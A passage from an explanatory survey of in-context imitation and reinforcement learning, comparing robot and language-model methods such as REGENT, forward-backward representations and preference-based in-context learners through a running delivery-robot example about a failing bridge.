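Here D contains one or a few demonstrations. During training, the model typically sees one recording of a task and learns to predict the actions in another recording of the same task. This is still behaviour cloning, but over so many tasks that the model has to infer from D which one to perform. *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction* (2024) does this with a robot arm by prompting a transformer with recordings of a person operating the arm remotely. The method doesn't need a reward in the context or build one, unlike methods that first turn the demonstration into a vector representing a reward.

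### Demonstrations from before and after the change

The classic worry concerns demonstrations recorded before the dynamics changed. A user can also record a new one after the change, which is much easier for the robot. For a case where the bridge has deteriorated and the first crossing fails, the table compares a robot that repeats the demonstrated route with one that infers the route's purpose and remembers what happened on earlier deliveries.

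| Demonstration in the context | Robot that repeats the route | Robot that infers the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Old: she crosses the sound bridge | 7 on average | 7, then 10 |
| New: she knows about the bridge and takes the detour | 10 | 10 |
| New: she tries the bridge once, turns back and takes the detour | 7 | 10, if it learns from her failure |

With a demonstration of the detour, even the robot that repeats the route matches re-optimization from its first delivery. But the demonstrator did the adapting when she found out about the bridge and chose the best route. If someone repairs the bridge, the same robot will keep taking the detour.

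Both robots earn 10 in that row, so a test with a fresh, competent demonstration cannot distinguish them. Most published tests use this kind of demonstration.

### REGENT: looking up similar moments

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, begin with a method that involves no training at all. At each step, it finds the demonstrated state most similar to the current one and repeats the action taken there. REGENT adds a transformer, which receives the 19 most similar demonstrated states with their actions, and blends its prediction with the copied action:

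π = e^(−λd) π_copy + (1 − e^(−λd)) π_θ

The distance d to the nearest demonstrated state runs from 0 to 1, and λ is 10. If the current state matches a demonstrated one exactly, REGENT copies the action taken there. At a distance of 0.1, the copied action has a weight of 37%, and at 0.5 its weight is less than 1%.

The researchers trained one version of REGENT on 145 simulated robot tasks and games, then compared it on new ones with JAT, an open reproduction of DeepMind's generalist agent Gato. REGENT has 139 million weights to JAT's 193 million, but it did better on the new robot-arm tasks and Atari games, even when JAT had 5 to 10 times as much training data or further training on the new demonstrations. On the ProcGen games, a REGENT model with 116 million weights beat MTT, an in-context imitator with 310 million. The ProcGen version received no rewards, so it learned what to do in each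 new game from the demonstrations alone.

The simple copying method also matched or beat these larger agents. Without the blend, REGENT's transformer did no better than random play in new environments, so much of its success depends on copying. REGENT also needs 25 to 100 recordings for each robot-arm task, at least 10,000 recorded states for each Atari game and 2 to 20 recordings for each ProcGen game. Rewards were still used earlier, to train the ProcGen demonstrators by reinforcement learning.

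REGENT includes a rare test in which the demonstrations come from the old dynamics. In the new ProcGen games, the researchers made actions "sticky", so the game had a 20% chance of repeating the previous action at each step. REGENT still did well, although no demonstration contained this effect. But the change is mild. When a repeated action knocks the agent off course, it can recover by looking up what the demonstrator did in the nearest state, because that action is usually still sensible.

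The failing bridge is different because the demonstrator's action no longer makes sense there. The near end of the bridge looks the same as it did in the recordings, so d is 0 and REGENT would copy "cross" each time. Its context holds the demonstrator's states, not its own failed attempts.

The method's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this case either. It guarantees that, in the environment where the demonstrator made her recordings, REGENT falls short of her by at most H²(1 − e^(−λd)), where H is the number of steps in an episode and d is now the distance from the most isolated state to the nearest demonstrated one. For an episode of 100 steps, this bound is useful only if d is below about 0.001.

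### Robots that need one demonstration

In 2026, two companies reported robots that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model with a 30-second context. A user inserts a 3- to 12-second recording of sensor data and movements, usually made with a pair of hand-held grippers. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money from a wallet, the model succeeded 59% of the time. After ten small updates to its weights, using about 50 demonstrations per task, it succeeded 83% of the time.

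Generalist AI did not train GEN-1.5 specifically to learn from its context. This is surprising because *RICL* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues), the follow-up to REGENT, found that robot models trained by imitation do not naturally learn this way. *RICL* added the ability with a further round of training.

Some of the demonstrations used to prompt GEN-1.5 came from a simulator, although its training data included no simulations. The real robot then performed the demonstrated tasks with objects in new positions and of new sizes. Simulated physics never exactly matches real physics, so these demonstrations came from different dynamics. But Generalist AI presents the results as examples, without a success rate or a measure of the mismatch. The model's most inventive behaviour, such as sweeping with a banana when it had no brush, came after changes to its weights, so it is not evidence of in-context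 adaptation.

*Introducing S1* describes a model from Skild AI, the company behind LocoFormer, the walking policy that adapts to unfamiliar bodies. S1 takes a video of the task as its prompt. In training, the demonstrations could differ from the robot's situation in scene, camera angle or body, so S1 had to learn to translate between the two. In one trial, an employee filmed themselves potting a plant, and the robot began the task 11 minutes after recording started.

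In a controlled comparison, Skild AI trained one model to follow video demonstrations and another to follow written instructions, with the same data and otherwise the same design. After training on 100,000 hours of data, the video-prompted model scored 66% on unseen tasks and the language-prompted model scored 9%. The language-prompted model needed further training on about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match the video-prompted model's performance with one demonstration. With 2,000 demonstrations, the language-prompted model reached 86%.

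These percentages are average success rates for individual steps, and people stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt every step. If steps succeeded independently, a robot with a 66% success rate would complete a five-step task unaided only about one time in eight. The gap between the two models is still large and indicates how much a demonstration can add to an instruction when the task is new.

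### Showing a general-purpose model what to do

General-purpose models that were never trained to control robots can also use demonstrations. In *RoboICL*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a written task, up to three recordings of an expert, and a running record of its own actions and their results. They tested the model on a real robot arm, which had to insert a peg, fold a towel and build a toy bridge, with objects in random positions. The average progress score rose from 14 out of 100 with no demonstration to 63 with one and 79 with three. Each average is from 15 trials.

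A demonstration can also lower performance. In simulation, one demonstration raised the score for building a tower from 16 to 100 but lowered the score for sorting objects from 100 to 71. Demonstrations also can't replace the robot's own experience. Liu and colleagues divided 24 places in the context between segments of the demonstration and of the robot's own history. On four tasks, the robot scored 80 with an even split, but 61 with 22 places for the demonstration and 2 for its history.

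*In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model needs to see robot actions. Its system, GPT-Policy, also uses GPT-6 Astra.

| Task | No demonstration | Video only | Robot video with actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a towel | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (human) | Not tested |
| Pick up a notebook | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (human) | Not tested |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (robot) | 3 of 3 |
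| Unplug and reinsert a plug | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 (robot) | 2 of 3 or 0 of 3 |

The paper gives one figure for the last result in its results table and the other in its text. The human videos are more interesting here because a person's hand moves differently from a gripper and the videos contain no commands the robot could replay. The model had to find its own movements to produce the same effect. Three trials per condition are too few to tell how reliably it can do this.

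Other tests of GPT-6 Astra give mixed results on how much demonstrations help. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), demonstrations raised its success rate from 11% to 50% across 36 variants of difficult handling tasks. A pilot study in *VICTR* (2026) found that ten demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5, a model built for robots. One suggested reason is that Astra can already work out what a task requires, so a record of its own attempts might help it more than demonstrations do.

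The systems differ in what changed between the demonstration and the test:

| System | What the model receives | What differs in the test | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| REGENT | Recordings with actions | Starting conditions | Actions repeat at random in the games |
| GEN-1.5 | Usually one recording with actions | Object positions, and sometimes sizes or the body | Same, except for prompts from simulation |
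| S1 | One video | Body and layout, and sometimes the objects | Same |
| RoboICL | One to three recordings with actions | Object positions, and in one test the towel | Same |
| GPT-Policy | A human or robot video, sometimes with actions | Body, when the video is of a person | Same |

A new body also changes the dynamics, but S1's training included many changes of body. REGENT had more trouble when the robot's body was new, struggling with both of the simulated bodies held out of its training.

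### Does the model infer the purpose or repeat the motion?

An experiment could separate these by making the demonstrated method fail. The researchers would record a delivery over the sound bridge, then test the robot on the failing bridge, giving it a memory of its attempts but no written goal. They would also test it with no demonstration and with a new demonstration of the detour. If the robot did worse with the old demonstration than with no demonstration, it would probably be copying the motion.

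The test would be more informative with a second recording, in which the demonstrator crosses the same bridge in the same way, but to inspect its far end. If the robot's crossing fails, it should take the detour to the customer after seeing the courier's recording, but may need to approach the bridge from the other side after seeing the inspector's. A robot that only repeats motions would react to the failure in the same way in both cases. Singh and colleagues made familiar methods fail for software agents, but they gave the agents an instruction instead of a demonstration.

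*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design by changing the objects. It keeps the human video the same and moves the robot's scene further from it in four stages. If the video shows someone making tea with a tea bag, the robot may find the same objects in the same places, the tea bag somewhere else, loose leaves, or only matcha powder. Matcha has to be mixed instead of steeped, so in the last scene the robot can still make tea, but not by the method in the video.

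Four models controlled real robots in five simple tasks, after training on ten demonstrations of each. Their average success rate was 42% both in the identical scene and with a new layout, 39% with a similar object, and 29% when the object worked differently. The model that did best in the first three conditions fell from 56% to 29% in the last. This suggests that the models rely on the demonstrated method, though some of the replacement objects may simply be harder to handle. The training changed the models' weights, so these results don't measure in-context adaptation alone. In simulation, without this training, no model succeeded in more than 13% of attempts on new tasks.

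S1's results follow a similar pattern. S1 performed well when Skild AI moved objects by up to 30 cm and replaced them with others that work the same way. Its performance dropped markedly when the new layout required the opposite arm for half the actions, so that the demonstration implied the wrong plan. When the demonstration suited the new layout, S1 held up much better than the language-prompted model. S1 can sometimes depart from its prompt, as when it watered a plant with a cup because there was no watering can, but Skild AI gives no success rate for such cases.

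GPT-6 Astra had trouble with a simpler change, a larger towel. After three demonstrations, it scored 100 at folding the original towel, 90 with a new one and 40 with a larger one. The goal was still a diagonal fold, but the model did not reliably adjust its movements to the towel's size. Liu and colleagues suspect that it followed the demonstrated motion too closely.

Training can push a model towards either kind of imitation. In *Entangle*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model on human videos matched moment by moment with robot recordings. Their loss is lower when the model's predictions resemble the recording paired with the video and higher when they resemble other recordings of the same task. This raised the average score on six new tasks from 65 to 84 out of 100.

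The closer imitation had odd side effects. When a person in the video swung a cloth in a circle and tossed it, the robot copied the swing more accurately but failed to toss the cloth. A version trained without the extra loss swung the cloth less accurately but did toss it. After watching someone pass a pen from one hand to the other, the robot made the same movements over an empty table. The same model also used a banana to sweep a block into a box after watching someone use a brush and dustpan. These are single examples, but they indicate that one model can sometimes copy a person's movements without their result and at other times achieve the result with a different object.

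Success alone doesn't prove that a model used the demonstration. Xiang and colleagues also trained a version that never saw human videos for the simulated tasks. It put bread in a basket 93% of the time, slightly more often than the full model, presumably because the scene made the goal obvious. But it stacked three blocks in the right order 2% of the time, compared with 70% for the full model.

Sometimes the robot should copy the motion because the method is part of the goal. In one of the Entangle tests, the robot had to reach a cup through an opening on the left, as the person in the video did, and lost 30 points for taking another route. The video doesn't show whether the person went left to follow a rule or because it was convenient. If the left opening is later blocked, the robot should stop if going left was a rule, but go round if it was only convenient. IRL faces the same ambiguity.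 An in-context imitator resolves it through tendencies it acquired in training.

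## Is re-optimization avoided, or only done in advance?

After the bridge deteriorates, re-optimization compares the two routes again and picks the detour. A pretrained agent can switch to the detour in one pass through a fixed network, so much of the comparison must have happened earlier. The in-context learners all relied on an optimizer during training: reinforcement learning set the weights of RL², an optimal policy supplied DPT's labels, and algorithm distillation copied a learner that was itself optimizing. The scope of this advance work is easiest to see in a method that stores its results explicitly.

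### Solving for every reward at once

In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) train a model on recorded movements through an environment, without rewards. When later given a reward, the model produces a policy without planning.

The method uses the successor measure, M, which is the discounted number of times a policy is expected to visit each state after a given action. M depends on the dynamics and the policy, but not on the reward. The expected return is the sum, over all states, of these expected visits multiplied by the state's reward.

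Two networks represent M. The backward network B turns each state into a vector of d numbers. The forward network F summarizes where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows a policy π_z, which is labelled by another vector, z. Training aims for

M(s, a, s′) = F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that comes from s′. A reward r then determines z, and z determines the policy:

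z = E[ r(s) B(s) ]

π_z(s) = the action a with the largest F(s, a, z) · z

The average in the first line runs over the training data, and F · z is the predicted return. During training, the researchers draw z at random, take the policy that maximizes F · z, and adjust both networks until they predict where that policy goes. Once the predictions are right, each policy chooses the best action according to its own true returns, so it is optimal. The optimization therefore happens during training, for a whole space of rewards.

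In the delivery example, the robot can reach 13 places: the near end of the bridge, two places beyond it, nine on the detour and the customer's door. Suppose the data cover these places equally, and B(s) is 13 in the position for the group containing s and 0 in every other position. Then z lists the total reward in each group. The reward at the door is 19, which is 20 for the parcel minus 1 for the last step.

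| Starting from the depot | Near end | Beyond the bridge | Detour | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F for the bridge route | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F for the detour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z for the usual reward | −1 | −2 | −9 | 19 |
| z with a toll of 7 | −1 | −9 | −9 | 19 |

With the usual reward, F · z is −1 − 2 + 19 = 16 for the bridge and −9 + 19 = 10 for the detour. With the toll, the bridge falls to 9 and the robot switches to the detour. The switch requires no new planning because only z changed.

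When the bridge fails nine times in ten, F changes. The robot now arrives at the near end 10 times on average, so the first row should be 10, 1, 0, 1 and the bridge should score 7. A model trained when the bridge was sound still predicts 16, so the robot still crosses. Forward-backward (FB) representations thus prepare an agent for new rewards when the dynamics stay the same, but Russell's argument for inferring rewards is about keeping the same rewards when the dynamics change.

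Four numbers are enough here because the robot makes only one choice. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. With fewer, the predicted return can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. Training may also fail to converge, because F depends on the policy and the policy depends on F. Their variant avoids this circular dependence by predicting the future of the fixed policy that collected the data, then improving on that policy by a single step. It does less optimization in advance, yet it scored 24% higher on average across ten domains.

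Some optimization can also happen at deployment. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports that searching for a better z over a few tens of episodes in the environment improved performance by 10 to 40%.

### Turning a demonstration into a reward vector

The vector z can also be computed from a demonstration. *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) assigns a reward to every state the expert visited, with larger rewards for states that are rare in the training data. The formula for z then reduces to the average of B over the states the expert visited.

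Another version searches for the z whose policy best predicts her actions. Each π_z is trained to be nearly optimal for some reward, so this amounts to IRL, except that the policies for the candidate rewards already exist.

The researchers tested both versions on 21 simulated tasks, with one demonstration per task. The table gives the average return as a share of the expert's return.

| Method | Score | Time to produce a policy |
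|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 30.9% | 3 hours 14 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the expert | 70.0% | 7 hours 3 minutes |
| FB, average of B | 68.8% | Under 5 seconds |
| FB, search for the best z | 68.2% | 1 minute |

The same idea works for more complex bodies. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues trained Meta Motivo, a simulated humanoid that accepts a movement to imitate, a goal or a reward as its prompt.

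The speed does not make the inferred reward more reliable under new dynamics. Suppose the demonstrator crosses the sound bridge, and the averaging method gives 1 point for each of the four places she reaches. The bridge route scores 4, and the detour scores 1 for reaching the customer's door. On the failing bridge, the bridge route scores 10 + 2 + 1 = 13 even with a correct F, because the robot collects a point each time it ends up back at the near end. The robot therefore keeps trying to cross. The reward that gave 5 points per attempt had the same flaw.

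### A second vector for the dynamics

Training on both kinds of bridge doesn't help if F can't distinguish them. With equal numbers of each, F averages 5.5 visits to the near end. The bridge then scores 11.5, so the robot always crosses.

Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, found this kind of averaging in mazes whose doors and walls moved. Ordinary FB did no better there than random movement. Their repair, Belief-FB, adds a transformer that reads a set of transitions, without rewards, and summarizes the dynamics as a vector h. They train it to predict the next state from the current state, the action and h. The forward network then takes h as an additional input:

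F(s, a, h, z)

A further version, Rotation-FB, trains in each environment mainly on values of z that point in roughly the same direction as that environment's h. Policies for different dynamics then occupy separate regions and interfere less.

In the tests, the agent received the true reward and one recording of random exploration in an environment not used in training. Higher scores are better.

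| Method | New room layouts | New mazes | Ant in new winds | Scene with lower friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FB | 0.15 | 0.10 | 250 | 0.20 |
| FB given an environment label | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50 | 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.40 | 0.45 | 550 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.61 | 0.55 | 640 | 0.55 |

The version with a label for each environment scored 0.90 or more on the training rooms, mazes and scenes but failed on new ones. A label can be used to retrieve a stored solution, but it contains no information about which environments are alike. The vector h includes that information. In the wind task, the vectors formed a circle that matched the wind's direction, including directions that Bobrin and colleagues had held out.

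This is in-context adaptation with separate inputs for what is wanted and how the world works. It still depends on the exploration. In the rooms and mazes, the agents did poorly when the recording was shorter than one 100-step episode, and the researchers warn that random exploration could fail in more complex environments. If the robot never tried the bridge during the recording, h would be uninformative about the bridge. These tests also don't show how the method would perform with a reward inferred from demonstrations.

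*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) presents a more recent method that infers z from demonstrations and prepares for new dynamics without training on them. It chooses the z that best matches the expert under the worst dynamics within a set range. On simulated walking robots, the resulting policies lost less return than ordinary FB imitation when gravity, friction or motor strength changed. Finding z took 5 or 10 minutes per task, compared with 1 minute for ordinary FB and more than 5 hours for robust methods that train on each task separately.

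This policy is robust, not adaptive, because z stays the same whatever the robot encounters. Its target is also the expert's old policy, applied in the states she would reach under the new dynamics. For example, the target at the near end of a failing bridge is to cross, because that is what her old policy does there.

### What a transformer works out from its context

In FB, the researchers decide in advance what each vector represents, but a transformer trained only to predict good actions has to learn its own way of using the context. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained small transformers with the DPT method and examined what these models compute.

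The experiments use two kinds of maze. One is an open 5 × 5 grid with a hidden reward, where movement always works the same way. The other is a branching tree with up to seven levels and a reward at the end of one branch. The trees differ between tasks, so the dynamics vary too. The tests use a full tree of 127 places that was absent from training. Every place appears as a list of ten random numbers, redrawn for each task. The context is a record of an agent wandering through the maze.

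In the grid, the model usually came close to the best possible return once the record contained a single reward. When the record showed a roundabout route, the model took the shortest one in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% expected by chance. These shortest routes often went through places missing from the record.

To find out how, Fang and Rajan tried to read certain quantities from the network's internal activity, and blocked its access to selected memories, each a single move in the record. In the grid, the network's second layer contained the current position and the direction of the goal, and the model then moved in that direction. Blocking memories of the places between its position and the goal made no difference, so the model was not tracing a route step by step when it chose an action.

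The tree requires a different method. The best action is to move back towards the root, except at the six places on the way from the root to the reward. The evidence suggests that the model links recorded moves backwards from the reward as it processes the context, and marks the memories on this path. When it has to act, it looks up memories of its current place and takes the branch they indicate if they are marked. Otherwise it heads for the root. The last layer gave the same answer when it could use only memories of the current place.

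Linking moves backwards from a goal resembles what planning algorithms do, but the transformer does it before it has to choose an action and stores the results with its memories. Some of the work of re-optimization therefore happens inside the network at deployment. Fang and Rajan place the method outside the standard categories of reinforcement learning because they found neither step-by-step planning nor estimates of future reward that could guide the agent through the whole tree.

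The method also fits its training tasks closely. Moving straight towards the goal works in an open grid but would fail if a wall or a broken bridge blocked the path. The grid's dynamics never varied in training, so the training tasks did not require a more general method.

The researchers then set every reward in the context to zero. In the grid, the agent's internal map of which places lie near each other hardly changed. In the tree, the map matched the true distances less well, although its branching shape remained visible. Without rewards, the tree agent headed for the root. A model can learn the layout from states and actions alone, but it needs the reward to determine where to go.

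### Must an adaptable agent contain a model?

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind prove that a policy must contain information about the dynamics if it chooses well after each of a large set of known changes to its environment. An approximate causal model, which describes how the environment's variables affect one another, can be reconstructed from the policy's choices. When the loss of return is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it.

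The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worthwhile when the chance of rain exceeds 50%. Experimenters make it rain on a known share of days and leave the weather alone on the rest. If the agent starts carrying an umbrella when that share reaches 37.5%, the chance of rain on the other days must be 20%, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

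This calculation requires the agent's reward function. If an umbrella were worthwhile only above a 60% chance of rain, the same behaviour would imply a 36% chance. Richens and Everitt assume that the reward is known and never changes. They also consider only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as whether to carry an umbrella. A robot that crosses a bridge changes its own position, so their theorem does not cover it.

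Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover actions with consequences. Their environment is finite and fully observed, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal made up of as many as n steps in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

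√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

To estimate P for the bridge, one could offer the robot a choice between two goals, such as crossing at most 10 times in 100 attempts or crossing more than 10 times. Its choice indicates which is likelier, and varying the number narrows down P. For the failing bridge, where P is 0.1, the estimate from an agent with δ = 0.1 is off by at most 0.14 with goals of 11 steps, which is larger than P itself, and by at most about 0.045 with goals of 101 steps. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain such a model.

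A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to environments that the agent cannot fully observe.

The theorems establish that a policy contains this information, but not that the agent plans with it. They also do not cover how an agent discovers a change, because the 2024 theorem matches each policy to a change that has already been identified, and the 2025 theorem assumes fixed dynamics. The 2025 theorem also requires competence at many goals, so it does not apply to agents trained for a single goal, such as many walking robots.

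Both theorems assume the goal is given. Richens and colleagues derive a model from a policy and a goal. They contrast this with planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal, and with IRL, which derives a goal from a policy and a model. Applied to the delivery robot, their method could reveal that crossings succeed one time in ten, but not how many extra steps a delivery is worth.

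## Who supplies the reward in the context, and what can go wrong with it?

An agent can learn from the rewards in its context how many extra steps a delivery is worth, but something has to produce those rewards while the agent is acting. For example, when DPT explores on its own, it needs a reward from the test environment after every action, as *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) describes. In a simulator, the program that runs the environment also computes the reward, but a delivery robot on a real street has no such program.

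IRL exists because people often can't write down the reward they have in mind. A method that needs a reward after every action works only if somebody has already specified that reward. Dong, He and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* that specifying rewards is harder when training across many tasks, because the rewards must mean the same thing in all of them. For example, a network that has learned to treat a reward of 20 as a completed delivery may misinterpret a customer's ratings out of 5.

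The objection doesn't apply to agents such as LocoFormer, which adjust to new dynamics without taking a reward as input. It is also less serious when success is easier to recognize than to describe. For example, a customer can press a button when her parcel arrives without defining a good delivery. A reward in the context only has to score what the robot did, whereas a full reward function has to score every situation the robot might reach.

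### Four possible sources

The table shows where the delivery robot might get its rewards.

| Source | Example | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or programmed check | A scanner at the customer's door registers the parcel | Someone has defined success in advance | The scanner is still at the old address |
| Human rater | The customer scores each delivery | Someone has the time and sees what matters | She sees the parcel but not the flower bed the robot crossed |
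| The model's own judgement | The model scores its own camera images | The model already knows what a good delivery is | One misunderstanding affects both the action and the score |
| Inferred reward | A function learned from demonstrations scores each step | The demonstrations rule out the harmful alternatives | The function rewards the old route |

A programmed check is the easiest source of reward to use in experiments. In *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025), a pretrained transformer with fixed weights improves a robot's movements when physical properties such as friction or mass vary. Researchers still have to specify what counts as a good attempt by supplying a cost function, which is a reward with its sign reversed, to score each one.

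### Combining an inferred reward with in-context learning

An inferred reward could meet the objection directly. Engineers would first use IRL to obtain a reward function r̂ from demonstrations. In the new environment, a program would compute r̂ for each step and write the result into the agent's context:

Dₜ = { (sᵢ, aᵢ, r̂(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁), sᵢ₊₁) : i < t }

A network already trained to learn from rewards would then choose actions from π_θ(aₜ | sₜ, Dₜ). IRL would supply the reward, and in-context learning would replace re-optimization.

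On the failing bridge, this robot could earn 97 over ten deliveries if r̂ were correct. Suppose instead that r̂ includes the false bonus of 6 for getting across. Crossing then looks better than the detour in the context, so a good in-context learner settles on the bridge, the same mistake that re-optimization makes. If r̂ gives 5 for every attempt to cross, each failed crossing appears in the context as a success. Using r̂ in the context avoids computing a new policy, but it doesn't help identify which of the many rewards that fit the demonstrations is correct.

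Dong and colleagues built a closely related system that infers rewards in context from comparisons instead of demonstrations, then passes them to an in-context learner.

### Comparisons instead of rewards

Dong and colleagues remove numerical rewards from both training and deployment. The context contains judgements about which of two options is better, in one of two formats. The first compares two actions at every step:

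D = { s₁, (a₁, a₁′, y₁), …, s_H, (a_H, a_H′, y_H) }

Here y records which action the rater prefers, and H is the number of steps. The second format compares two whole attempts, ξ and ξ′, with a single label:

D = { ξ, ξ′, y }

A comparison contains less information than two scores, but it still depends on what the rater wants. A common model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that she prefers ξ as

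P(ξ preferred to ξ′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(ξ) − R(ξ′))))

where R is the total reward of an attempt. Suppose the customer compares two deliveries made after the bridge deteriorated. In one, the robot got across on its tenth attempt and took 13 steps. In the other, it took the detour in 10. The true returns are 7 and 10, so she prefers the detour with a probability of 95%. With a bonus of 6 for crossing, the returns would be 13 and 10, and she would prefer the detour only 5% of the time. One answer in favour of the detour is therefore about 20 times likelier under the true reward. The demonstrator's trips over the sound bridge could not settle this.

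A rater who compares whole attempts only has to judge the results. To compare single actions, such as "cross" and "turn back" at the near end of the bridge, she has to know that the bridge is failing and work out which action has the higher long-run value. In the experiments, a program generated the step labels from this long-run value, so the labels already contain much of the answer that re-optimization would compute.

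Dong and colleagues trained three kinds of model:

- **DP²T** copies DPT's training, including its optimal-action labels, but has comparisons in its context.
- **ICPO** (in-context preference optimization) uses step comparisons and needs no optimal-action labels. Training raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the rejected one.
- **ICRG** (in-context reward generation) uses comparisons of whole attempts, and is the one that infers rewards.

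ICRG's reward model, R_ψ, reads a pair of attempts and gives each step a number. Its training maximizes

log σ( Σₕ R_ψ(sₕ⁺, aₕ⁺ | D) − Σₕ R_ψ(sₕ⁻, aₕ⁻ | D) )

where σ is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula, and plus and minus mark the preferred and rejected attempts. In a new task, R_ψ reads one labelled pair and then adds estimated rewards to another recording that has none. That recording becomes the context for a policy of the kind described in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026), which normally reads true rewards. Both the inference of the reward and the choice of actions take place with fixed weights.

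The tests used new goals in Dark Room (the grid with an invisible goal) and in a task where a robot arm reaches for a point. The new models received at most three recordings per task. The two baselines were DPT, which had true rewards in its context, and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trained from scratch on each test task for 1,000 episodes.

| Test | Result |
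|---|---|
| Dark Room, step comparisons | DPT did best, but the preference models matched it when the recordings were of high quality |
| Robot arm, step comparisons | ICPO consistently beat DPT |
| Robot arm, whole attempts | ICRG beat DP²T, and both beat SAC, but they did less well than with step comparisons |

Comparisons can replace numerical rewards, at least when only the goal changes. None of the tests changed the dynamics. ICPO's win over DPT is harder to interpret because the paper lists the target position among the arm's observations. If the policy received that position, the comparisons were not its only source of information about the goal.

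In practice, people would have to supply the comparisons unless a model can. In a pilot study, GPT-4.1 labelled all 100 pairs of Dark Room attempts correctly, while several smaller models did poorly because they miscounted visits to the goal. But GPT-4.1's prompt included the goal's location, and anyone who can write that prompt could give the location to the agent instead.

### Prompting a language model with rewards

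A general-purpose language model can receive rewards without any special training. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, use a simple loop:

1. The model receives a task description and produces an answer.
2. A reward function scores the answer, or individual steps of it.
3. The answer and its score, marked with the word "Reward", go into the context.
4. The model tries again, with an instruction either to try something different or to build on its best attempts.

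The loop gives the model no written criticism, unlike the rival methods Self-Refine and Reflexion, which have the model write comments on its earlier attempts.

In the Game of 24, the model must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. GPT-4.1 both attempted the puzzles and supplied the reward, rating from 0 to 3 how likely each step was to lead to a solution. Over 50 attempts per puzzle, it solved 90% of 100 puzzles at least once. Self-Refine reached 47% and Reflexion 44%. Independent attempts reached 49%, even though a program with the correct answers picked out the successes.

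Self-scoring can work because checking is often easier than solving. If 4 and 6 remain in the Game of 24, the model can easily see that they multiply to 24, even if it would not have thought of the steps that left those numbers. But the score adds no outside information. A robot that judged its own deliveries could recognize that a trip with nine failed crossings went badly, but it could not discover that the customer had moved.

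The loop also did well in two other settings. In creative writing, where GPT-4.1 scored its own text against a reference passage, an AI judge preferred the results to Reflexion's 59% of the time and to Self-Refine's 86% of the time. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini received the game's own rewards and ended about 20% ahead of the other methods. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B solved 47% with the loop and 43% with Self-Refine, but when its reasoning mode was on, it solved 80% with the loop and 83% with Self-Refine.

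Song and colleagues tested whether the rewards mattered. Performance fell when they set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts. Asking the model for a different answer each time, without rewards, worked much worse than the full loop. In another test, the model had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, and was scored on its overlap with the real text. Its scores kept improving for 200 rounds, while those of the other methods soon levelled off. The model could not have known the content of those abstracts, so here the score supplied information from outside.

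### Do language models use the rewards?

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran a similar loop with Qwen-3.5-9B on two sets of programming problems and on ScienceWorld, and varied only the rewards. Reversing the rewards, so that the worst attempts got the best scores, lowered performance slightly on the programming problems. Using random rewards or no rewards made almost no difference. Under all these conditions, the model still beat independent attempts by a clear margin.

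They also gave six models a fixed set of five earlier attempts at each of 60 programming problems. True rewards beat independent attempts and both kinds of false reward in only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem. In another 133, the model improved but did at least as well with false rewards, and in the other 213 it did not improve. The measure is strict because a tie counts against the true rewards.

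A closer look at Qwen-3.5-9B suggests that it mostly imitates what it sees. The table shows how often it reproduced one particular earlier program.

| What the context contains | Worst program | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten earlier programs without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| The same programs with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with the program in question moved to the end | 3.2% | 13.2% |

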